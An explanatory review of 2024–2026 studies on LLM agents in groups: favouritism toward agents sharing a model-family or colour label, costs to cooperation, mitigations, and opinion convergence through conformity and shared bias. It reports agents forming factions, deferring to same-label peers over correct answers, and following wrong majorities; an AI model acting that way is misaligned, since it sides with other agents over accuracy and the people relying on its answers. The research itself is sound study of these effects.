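Some agents side with a group just because they share its label, while others are influenced more by how each group has behaved. Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree. In one, agents split along whatever labels the researchers showed them, including arbitrary colours. In the other, labels had only a small effect once favouring a fellow member left the agent worse off, and most of the favouritism came from what the agent had seen the groups do.

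The agents in the previous section had attitudes only towards individuals. A group label lets an agent favour or oppose another agent it has never met. Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and they gain nothing by it.

### Two games, with and without labels

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9, 12 or 25 agents into cooperative games. The agents ran on three, four or five families of small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. In every round, each agent votes and sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. There are two games:

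- In Leader Election, the agents choose a representative. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. Agents may vote for themselves.
- In Exclusion, they vote on whom to remove, and a removal takes about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest model family in time. Twelve agents from four equal families must therefore remove nine of their number in 20 rounds.

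The researchers varied only what they told the agents about one another. Without labels, an agent saw the others as "agent_0", "agent_1" and so on. With true labels, it also saw its own model family and everyone else's. With shuffled labels, every agent had a false family name. In a fourth version, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. They ran each configuration 50 times.

To look for camps, Del Giudice and colleagues built an "agreement graph" from the votes. If the coder sends its vote to the tester in four rounds, and the tester's next vote matches it three times, the link from coder to tester has a weight of 3/4. The researchers divided the average weight of links between agents with the same label by the average for agents with different labels. They also used an algorithm to sort the agents into communities, based on the number of matching votes (three in the example)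 instead of the share. They then scored how closely the communities matched the labels, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means an exact match. They counted a group as split only if both the ratio and the score were statistically significant.

| Labels the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (compared with true families) | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
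| Shuffled families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Colours that cut across families | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Agents split along the visible labels in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names, but never split along their true families in the 12 experiments without labels. Groups with families of equal size split just as much, so unequal sizes did not cause the split.

When the labels were false, the camps mostly did not match the true families. The only exceptions were groups of nine with families of four, three and two. In such a group, everyone can have a false label only if all the members of one family get the same one, so the labels and the true families overlap. The models were also poor at spotting a false label. When the researchers asked them which family they belonged to, models without a label named the right one in 35% of answers, and models with a false label repeated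 it in 78%.

The colours show that agents can divide by label without associating the label with any reputation. In Exclusion, colours divided the agents more cleanly than family names did. Removing Gemma weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. In groups of nine with equal families, the Leader Election score with true labels fell from 0.53 to 0.27.

It is less clear that agents were more easily persuaded by those who shared their label. The first measure gives a weight of zero to pairs that never made contact, so it depends on whom agents write to as well as whom they agree with. For example, nine agents might form three families of three, with half of all messages leading to a matching vote regardless of labels. If each agent writes to both other members of its family but to only three of the six outsiders, the average weight is 0.5 within families and 0.25 between them. The ratio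 is then 2, even though labels have no effect on persuasion. The measured ratio for such groups in Leader Election was 2.46. The communities depend on contact in the same way. A group that talks mostly within labels is still split, but hiding the labels might help mainly by changing who talks to whom.

### Why would agents follow a meaningless label?

Del Giudice and colleagues call their games "no-stakes" because the group succeeds or fails together and no agent gains by backing its own family, but the prompts leave room for self-interest. Agents in Leader Election read that the winner would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would relay humans' orders. In Exclusion, an agent that loses the vote stops participating. An agent that wants a sympathetic leader, or wants to stay in the game, has a reason to look for allies, and the label is the only initial clue to who they might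 be.

The messages fit this explanation. With true labels, about 60% of messages in Leader Election and 32–39% in Exclusion named a model family, compared with none without labels. In one game with shuffled labels, a Qwen model that had been told it was GPT dropped a Qwen-labelled candidate because supporting it "weakens our collective influence". In another, an agent proposed removing a GPT agent to cut that "faction" from three members to two, although the prompt had mentioned no factions.

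### What the split cost

Groups with labels took longer and failed more often. The arrows compare groups without labels to groups with true ones.

| Game | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
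| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |

The paper summarises this as a fall in success from 96% to 81%, with 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that a model produces). The averages for success and rounds leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where almost every group failed, but the average for tokens includes it. Including that game in the success average barely changes the size of the drop, which is then from 81% to 67%.

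The voting thresholds help explain the harm. In a group of 12 with four equal families, a leader needs nine votes, the combined votes of three families. If two families hold out for their own candidates, nobody can win. A lower threshold would probably make such a split less harmful, but the study tested only one threshold per game.

Labels also hurt performance on questions with right answers. In a third game, agents discussed a question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science problems, and the elected leader's answer became the group's. True labels reduced the success rate from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve. In one of these games, a Qwen agent with the correct answer voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong answer, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round it adopted the wrong answer, which eventually became the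 group's.

The study tested only small open-weight models, so it doesn't show how larger commercial models would behave. The researchers also designed the two main games themselves, because they found no existing benchmark that met their requirements. Agents in real projects usually have more information than a number and a label, which might weaken the label's influence.

### What happens when favouritism costs something

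Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic, and found that group labels alone had little effect when giving required a sacrifice. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider. Each agent's log recorded what it gave, what it received, and the group of everyone involved.

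After that, the agents made a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. In the costless task, an agent had to give away all ten points and could keep none. In the costly task, it could keep as many as it liked. Favouritism is the number of points for the insider minus the number for the outsider. Chen compared three situations to separate two effects:

- The label effect is how much favouritism increases when the agent sees the group labels but has no history.
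- The history effect is how much it increases again when the agent also sees its log from the ten rounds.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

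The first two rows show the usual pattern. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points in the costless task, and for all twelve the effect was about 2 to 7 points smaller in the costly task. The history effect in the costly task was positive for 13 of the 15 models and about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of them. It also extended to labelled strangers who had never played. With GPT-4.1-mini, history added 3.49 points of favouritism between two such strangers, almost as much as between familiar agents.

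The costless task can't show whether history matters for a model like Terra. Terra's label effect of 9.57 and history effect of 0.43 add up to 10, the highest possible score, so history had almost no room to raise the score.

The costly task has a related problem, because an agent that keeps points has fewer left to show favouritism with. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini with no history kept about four points when given the option, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. If it gave away six points with a gap of 2.6, the insider got 4.3 and the outsider 1.7, so the insider's share was 72%, compared with about 81% in the costless task. By this estimate, roughly two thirds of the fall in the label effect came from giving away fewer points, and the rest from favouring insiders less strongly.

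Most models kept no more than 2.8 points when they had a history, compared with 3.4 to 8.7 without one. Part of the history effect therefore comes from greater generosity, as Chen acknowledges. It would help to report the insider's share of the points given alongside the gap.

The size of the effect also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. The effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings in only nine models, and Chen limits the strong form of the claim to those nine.

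### Histories written by the experimenter

After live play, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always did the same. But these agents had also played the earlier rounds evenly, so they had never seen favouritism. To find out how they would act after seeing it, Chen replaced the live history with a scripted one. The table shows favouritism in the costly task, with group labels hidden at the moment of choice.

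| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Even-handed histories nearly eliminated favouritism. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, all the models gave more to the outsider. They are therefore unlikely to have merely recognised the study and repeated Tajfel's result, which was favouritism towards insiders. Astra's evenness in live play therefore depended on its having started evenly. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but, unlike the other models, mostly declined to favour its own group, even after a history in which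 both groups had favoured their own members.

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, but some of them may instead be repaying good treatment. In live play, an agent's log records only its own exchanges. When each group favours its own members, the agent therefore sees its own group treat it well and outsiders treat it badly. If the scripted logs have the same form, an agent that conforms and an agent that repays would often make the same choice.

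One of the scripts partly separates these explanations. When agents saw only what they had given in the past, not what they had received, they had nobody to repay, yet 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured insiders by about 4.5 to 8 points. These models seem to have continued their own pattern. Astra's favouritism was only 0.23 under this script, compared with 4.96 when it saw only what others had done, so repayment could explain its behaviour as well as conformity does.

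Labels help turn personal experience into factions. If an agent treats strangers according to how others with the same label treated it, a few good or bad encounters can set its attitude towards a whole group.

### One agent's record against its group's

The last column of the table shows what happens when an individual's conduct conflicts with the group's. Both groups had favoured their own members, but the insider here had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the outsider, while the four smallest, including GPT-4.1-mini, still sided with the insider.

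Visible group labels made it harder for mid-sized models to judge colleagues by their generosity. GPT-4.1 favoured the generous outsider by 1.6 points when labels were hidden, but it favoured the stingy insider by 0.5 points when they were visible. A label can therefore distract an agent from evidence it already has about a colleague.

One member's misconduct also had little effect on how agents treated the rest of the group. In another test, the history showed a member of the agent's own group cheating. On 14 of 15 models, the agent then gave the cheater no points. Favouritism towards the group's other members changed by less than 1 point, also on 14 of 15 models.

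### Betrayal and repair

Agents sided less with their own group when the group took part in targeting them. Chen scripted five rounds in which two named members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Afterwards, the agents said they identified more with the other group than with their own. On 12 of 15 models, they also gave much less to members of their own group who were not involved. They mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other group.

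Then either the two persecutors apologized, the points they had taken were returned, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the two, or nothing happened. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Terra. Group identification runs from −6 (the agent identifies entirely with the other group) to +6 (entirely with its own).

| Response | Identification after the betrayal | Identification 15 rounds later | Favouritism 15 rounds later |
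|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −1.3 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | −1.3 | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| Reprimand by the group | −1.2 | +1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models, though the stronger models still gave the persecutors themselves almost nothing, whatever the response. Chen takes the reprimand's effect as evidence of conformity, since a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But the members who issued it had themselves gone along with the persecution, so the agent may have been rewarding them for changing sides.

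Agents could also change allegiance when they moved to a new group. When they then chose between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new, agents on 14 of 15 models favoured the one from the new group. But most models refused nearly all free offers to change group, including offers to join a richer one, although GPT-4o accepted 93% of the time when the richer group invited it.

### Do the two studies disagree?

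These findings could be reconciled if a label is enough to make agents favour their own group when they lose nothing by it, but observed conduct matters when favouring it would lose them something. In Leader Election, voters lose no points by choosing a candidate with the same label, so the game resembles Chen's task, where favouring one's own group also carried no penalty.

Language-model agents can favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them choose among 13 ways to share points between two others. The agent making the choice gained nothing. Option 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favoured the insider, the recipient from the agent's own group. In one version, option 4 gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. When agents chose between an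 insider and an outsider, the average option was between 2.84 and 4.67, depending on how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When both recipients came from the same group, the average was close to neutral, between about 6.5 and 6.9.

The favouritism vanished when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted of humans, and the averages were 6.7 to 7.0. So even when agents lose nothing by favouring their own group, whether they do so depends on how the other group is labelled. An agent may side against other agents because of their colour and still treat human outsiders fairly.

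*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of similar personas instead of labels. An agent answered a question, then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona. When both peers were wrong, GPT-4o agents that had first answered correctly adopted the similar peer's error more often than the dissimilar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, this gap grew from 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points as the difference between the two peers' personas increased. At the largest difference, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when both peers were wrong, 58% when the dissimilar peer was right, and 87% when the similar peer was right.

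Cost can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed no label effect even in Chen's costless task. The two main studies had no models in common, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Favouritism could also hurt the agents in the games, because a split group could fail, and then every agent in it failed. That loss was shared and uncertain, unlike in the Chen task where an agent immediately lost a point for each point it gave. Agents may respond only to immediate, certain losses of their own, but neither study compared the two kinds of loss.

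The agents' behaviour also played a part in the games. After the first round, agents read messages that sometimes appealed openly to a shared label. The label may have started the split, and the agents' behaviour may then have kept it going. Chen's live societies could work the same way. Models that respond to labels would favour insiders early on, and agents would then copy the favouritism recorded in the logs. Astra never began favouring insiders, so it had no favouritism of its own to copy. This seems to me a better explanation than cost alone.

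A direct test would run the same models in both settings, charge agents for some of their votes, and score the first round separately. If the agents split into factions in the first votes, before any messages arrived, the label alone would be the cause. If factions appeared only later, the agents' behavior would be the more likely cause.

### Hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend not showing agents which model family the others belong to. In their experiments, hiding this information prevented splits along family lines and improved results, and it takes almost no effort to implement. They suggest that the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, keep the information for assigning tasks, finding faults and establishing who was responsible.

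It matters when the labels are hidden, because agents can remember who belongs to which group once they have learned it. In Chen's experiments, hiding the labels after ten rounds did not end favouritism, since agents recognised individuals by name. Giving the candidates new names ended it on 14 of 15 models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, favouritism fell by the full 10 points.

But new names also erase each agent's record. A planner could no longer tell the tester that caught its last three bugs from the one that missed them, and a badly behaved agent would start with a clean record. Stronger models would lose the evidence that lets them side with a generous outsider, and agents could no longer use reputation to decide whether to cooperate. A better compromise is probably to hide group labels from the start and give every agent a unique, permanent name, as in Del Giudice and colleagues' unlabelled games.

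Hiding agents' identities from one another has a drawback even when the orchestrator keeps a record of them. If three testers that run on the same model all approve a release, they may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A planner that can't see the model families can't allow for this and has to rely on the orchestrator to do so. People can still use the orchestrator's records to trace the mistake afterwards. But when agents belong to different companies, there may be no orchestrator that everyone trusts with those records, and hiding identities could then make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

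Del Giudice and colleagues also suggest replacing family names with descriptions of what each agent is good at, but agents might still side with those who share their description. If five agents are tagged "tester" and four "coder", those tags are shared labels, and meaningless colours were enough to split a group. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents split along job descriptions.

Developers who need to keep identities visible could instead tell agents to ignore them. Lei and colleagues found that instructing an agent to judge answers only by their correctness, regardless of who gave them, reduced its bias more than two longer reasoning procedures did. They tested this only on GPT-4o, with one set of questions and no continuing relationships between agents, so it is uncertain whether the instruction would still reduce bias over many rounds in which other agents keep appealing to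 a shared label.

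## Do language-model agents come to agree on issues?

Groups of identical language-model agents usually drift towards agreement when each agent can hear all the others. They can stay divided when most of them hear only agents who already agree with them, when they are prompted to be biased, or when the model they run on rarely changes its answer. Agents that agree may have persuaded one another, but they may also have copied the majority or all leaned the same way from the start.

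Early experiments produced both agreement and division. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), agents in networks that Chuang, Goyal and colleagues built in 2024 drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents in echo chambers could move towards extreme positions.

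### Following the majority on an arbitrary choice

Majority-following is easier to isolate when the choice has no right answer. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) divided 50 agents evenly between two opinions named only "k" and "z". At each step, one agent saw a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, then chose which opinion to support. The prompt called the others its "friends" but didn't tell it to agree with them. The agent had no memory and couldn't see its own current opinion.

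The researchers swapped the two letters at random between steps so that a preference for one letter could not determine the outcome. Swapping would not have worked with "yes" and "no" because the models preferred "yes" too strongly.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, among the strongest models of the time, reached full agreement in all 20 runs, with each agent updating about ten times. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

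For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula gave a good approximation of the chance that an agent supports an opinion:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents supporting the opinion minus the share opposing it, and β is the "majority force". At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to support or oppose the opinion. The higher β is, the more reliably it follows the majority.

Full agreement is hard to reach in a large group. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). At β = 2, that is about 1.8%, so a group of 50 would have 0.9 dissenters on average and a group of 500 would have 9. A group becomes unanimous quickly only if it averages fewer than about one dissenter, so β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size.

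| Majority force β | Long-run share holding the majority opinion | Largest group that quickly becomes unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% | none |
| 1.2 | 83% | about 11 |
| 2 | 98% | about 55 |
| 3 | 99.7% | about 400 |

A group that does not become unanimous may still be very close to consensus. Even a group that stays evenly mixed has no lasting camps, because all the agents see nearly the same list and none remembers which side it was on.

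For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Longer lists did not seem to cause this, since the models did about as well on simple counting tasks of any length. The largest group that could agree quickly was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these numbers with Dunbar's estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, but replying to a list is much less demanding than maintaining a relationship.

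They also simulated what would happen if disagreement broke groups up. They started with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B and divided any group by opinion if it failed to become unanimous in the time allowed. This continued until the groups were small enough to agree, and one stable group had 25 members. The experiment shows how large a group can be before it stops agreeing, but not that agents would leave a group over a disagreement, because the researchers split the groups themselves.

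In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the setup was deliberately minimal and that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. Goals may not always have that effect. The agents in the previous section's leader elections shared a goal but agreed less often once they could see one another's group labels.

### When agents already prefer one side

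Most real issues are not arbitrary, and a model may favour one side before it hears from anyone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, from gun control to cats against dogs, and nine models. They added a bias h to the formula:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

A bias of 0.2 towards an opinion has the same effect as a majority for it that is 20 percentage points larger.

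The researchers varied how many agents held each opinion at the start. With Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on that and others on self-identification. When 45 did, nearly all groups settled on biological sex classification, so a large enough majority could override the model's preference. Even when runs ended on different sides, the agents within each group moved close to consensus.

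Agents running the same model always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", even when a large majority of them initially favored fossil fuels, because the model was biased toward renewable energy.

The formula predicts when a majority can keep a group on the side the model doesn't favour. A majority can't do this if β is 1 or less. At β = 2, it can if the bias is weaker than about 0.27, and at β = 3, if the bias is weaker than about 0.43. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the formula's condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In simulations that started with 95% of agents on the side the model didn't favour, the formula correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would move to the favoured side.

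The paper calls a group that stays there "misaligned", meaning only that it settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The term covers harmless preferences as well as safety-relevant ones.

Stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, can have a lasting effect on a group even after they are removed. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 that favoured the other side, then removed them. The original 50 had changed sides and did not change back, because each of them now saw a list of agents holding the new opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For a model with no bias and β = 2, the formula implies that about ten stubborn agents could flip a group of 50.

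Agents may also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. Dolan describes a follow-up by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models answered simple questions about images, such as which line matched another in length. The models were always right when they answered alone, but they began to choose a wrong line when the prompt said that a group had chosen it. They did so more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

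### Agreeing with the question

A shared bias can also come from the wording of the question. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They chose it because it has no accepted answer for a model to default to. Agents held opinions from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and all the agents in a group used the same model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

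In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The program then adjusted the listener's opinion by at most one point. Any two agents could meet.

In one set of runs, 20 agents started at each of the seven opinions. Within about 20 rounds, most agents had moved to "agree" or close to it, whether the statement was that the ship stayed the same or that it became different. The agents therefore reached opposite conclusions depending on the wording.

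Conformity can't easily explain this, because the groups started with no majority for either side. Good arguments can't easily explain it either, because the case for "the same" can't be both stronger and weaker than the case for "different". The paper's abstract reports consensus around the presented statement in almost every setting, including groups that started at the two extremes and groups in which most agents strongly disagreed.

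The two models reached agreement in different ways. Mistral agents were more likely to accept an argument the more its author agreed with the statement. Llama agents accepted nearly every argument, but they would have converged near the neutral point if they had accepted all opinions equally often. Even a slight preference for views that agreed with the statement therefore seems to have been enough to move them toward agreeing with it.

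The paper's abstract attributes the result partly to sycophancy, being too ready to go along with others. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) instead attributes convergence in such debates to an imbalance between accepting and rejecting. The second explanation fits Mistral better, because a purely sycophantic agent would also accept arguments against the statement.

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) mainly studies how a stubborn minority affects other agents, but it also provides a useful control. Its 50 agents ran on Llama 3.2 and discussed four policies, with opinions measured from −2 to +2. Each agent read everyone's opinion and reasons before updating its own. The table shows how far the ordinary agents, who started between −1 and +1, moved towards "agree" in ten rounds.

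| Policy | No stubborn agents | Ten agents fixed at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.92 |

Agents drifted towards "agree" on three of the four policies, even without stubborn agents to pull them that way. Political bias seems an unlikely explanation, since people who favour climate action often oppose stricter immigration policy. A general tendency to agree would explain these three results, but not the one for AI safety regulation. Reversing the statements, as Cau and colleagues did, would test this explanation.

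The stubborn agents still had a large effect. In a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which agents keep some attachment to their starting opinions, ten stubborn agents moved the others by only 0.47.

### Experiments in which agents stay divided

Restricting who hears whom can preserve disagreement, but the size of the effect depends on the model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) put 100 agents in fixed networks, again using the Ship of Theseus as the topic. All agents started at "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The networks differed in homophily, here the tendency of ties to connect agents with the same starting opinion. Homophily is measured on a scale from 0, where ties favour agents from the opposite side as strongly as possible, to 1, where they favour agents from the same side as strongly as possible.

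When each side had 50 agents, Llama 3.2 3B agents moved away from the extremes and mostly towards agreeing with the statement. They moved quickly when homophily was low and more slowly when it was high, and at a homophily of 1, several opinions remained after 100 rounds. Gemma 3 4B agents barely moved in any network, with about half strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing from start to finish.

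The Gemma agents stayed divided because they kept the opinions they were given, not because they polarised. When an agent rejects an argument, its score moves one point away from the speaker's. An agent already at the end of the scale can't move any further, so its score is the same whether it rejects every opposing argument or ignores them all.

The Llama agents' opinion changes at full homophily are harder to explain. Under the published rules, two agents with the same opinion never change each other's, so no agent could have changed its opinion if every tie had joined agents with identical starting opinions. Either the network had a few ties between the two sides, or the program differed from its description.

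The researchers then told each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. The table shows what happened when 90 agents started at "strongly disagree" and 10 at "strongly agree".

| Homophily | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Agree" becomes the main opinion | The agreeing minority grows substantially |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | "Agree" becomes the main opinion | About 90% stay on the disagreeing side |
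| 1 | The starting groups mostly remain | The starting groups remain |

At homophily of 0.5 or 0.75, most agents in the majority have neighbours who mainly disagree with the statement. Gemma agents stayed with that local majority, as expected if they conform. Llama agents went against it and ended up more favourable to the statement than when they had no information about their neighbours, which suggests that they share a tendency to agree.

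Jiang and colleagues let the ties between agents change as well. Their 50 agents ran on Phi-4, a 14.7-billion-parameter model, and discussed either gun control or abortion. Each had a persona, a memory and an opening statement that appeared in every later prompt. The starting positions came from Reddit comments. After every round, a fixed rule, rather than the language model, linked each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own starting position.

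In other runs, numerical agents that followed Friedkin and Johnsen's model replaced some or all of the language-model agents. The table compares the runs that used only language-model agents with those that used only numerical agents. Modularity measures how much more the network divides into clusters than would be expected by chance.

| Topic and agents | Variance of opinions | Modularity above chance |
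|---|---|---|
| Gun control, language model | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gun control, numerical | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, language model | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Abortion, numerical | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Clusters formed in every population, regardless of which of three kinds of network it started with. Jiang and colleagues attribute the clusters to the rule for changing ties, which is designed to connect agents with similar positions. The language-model agents were less divided than the numerical ones, and the researchers conclude that the language-model agents' opinions drew closer largely because agents gave up their own positions.

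Some of that movement may come from how the researchers measured opinions. A formula gives a numerical agent's exact opinion, but a program has to estimate a language-model agent's opinion from how strongly its text supports one side. Phi-4 also wrote the opening statement from a keyword that covered one of five ranges of opinion. An agent could therefore appear to have changed its opinion even if other agents had no influence on it. Running the same agents without showing them other agents' text would show how much of the change came from their neighbours.

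*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) most directly contradicts a general drift to consensus. According to Jiang and colleagues, polarisation emerged in the study in networks that thousands of agents formed themselves. It's hard to tell whether this reflects the agents' own tendencies, because a model that recognises a simulation of politics may reproduce the polarisation described in its training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* raises this problem for simulations generally.

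Researchers can also use incentives to shape the networks that agents form. In *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025), agents start with no ties and build them through posts, private messages and votes on one another's posts. Reward functions set their goals, such as getting attention or direct replies.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that end in agreement have designs that make lasting division difficult. In both of De Marzo and colleagues' studies, all the agents in a group run on the same model, see almost the same list and remember nothing, so they have no way to stay in separate camps. In Cau and colleagues' 2025 debates, each agent's opinion carries over from round to round, but the agents are otherwise identical and can all meet one another.

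Disagreement lasts longer when agents see different information or have a reason to keep their original views. If the network is divided into separate parts, a majority in one part need not affect the others. Personas and opening statements could remind agents of their original views, although Jiang and colleagues' agents changed theirs anyway. Prompting agents to show confirmation bias is more direct, because it instructs them to resist information that would bring them closer to agreement.

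Changing which agents are linked can help or hinder agreement. Linking agents to those with the closest opinions preserves disagreement, as in bounded-confidence models, while linking them to opponents gives a shared bias more chances to spread. None of these conditions fully determines the outcome. In the same fixed network, Llama agents changed their opinions and Gemma agents did not.

### Did the agents persuade one another?

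Agents can reach agreement through argument, conformity or a bias that all copies of a model share, and the final agreement looks much the same in each case. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing one part of an experiment at a time. The table shows the result expected from each cause alone.

| Change | Conformity | Shared bias | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a large majority on the other side | The outcome reverses | The outcome stays the same | The better-supported side still wins |
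| Ask agents without showing them anyone else's views | No drift | The same drift | Little or no drift |
| Show opinions but hide the reasons | Agents still agree | Agents still agree | Agreement weakens |
| Reverse the statement | Agents support the same position | Agents switch position if the bias is towards saying "agree" | Agents support the same position |

De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 study varied the starting majority and found both conformity and bias. The agents saw only one another's opinions, so argument can't explain these results. Cau and colleagues' test with a reversed statement points to a bias towards agreeing. Berjawi and colleagues' control without stubborn agents also suggests a shared bias, but the agents in that control read one another's reasons, so argument may have contributed.

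The evidence that agents come to agree through argument is weaker. Cau and colleagues found that agents often used logical fallacies. Llama agents arguing their case also repeated themselves, and only about 55% of their sentences were unique in the balanced setting. A better test would give agents different facts and ask a question they can answer only by combining them, as Alice, Bob and Charles did in the earlier lockdown example. If no agent held the answer at the start, conformity alone could not produce it.

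Group size also matters for separating these causes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) studies group size using the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared name. According to an announcement from City St George's, the size at which group behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding. De Marzo and colleagues write that, in this study, interaction could strengthen, weaken or reverse a bias that individual agents had. A preference measured in one agent therefore doesn't reliably predict what a hundred copies will choose.

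### Newer models and mixed groups

De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 study found that more capable models followed the majority more closely, but it is uncertain whether this also holds for models that reason at length before answering. The newest models in the study include GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, both much weaker than the leading models of autumn 2026.

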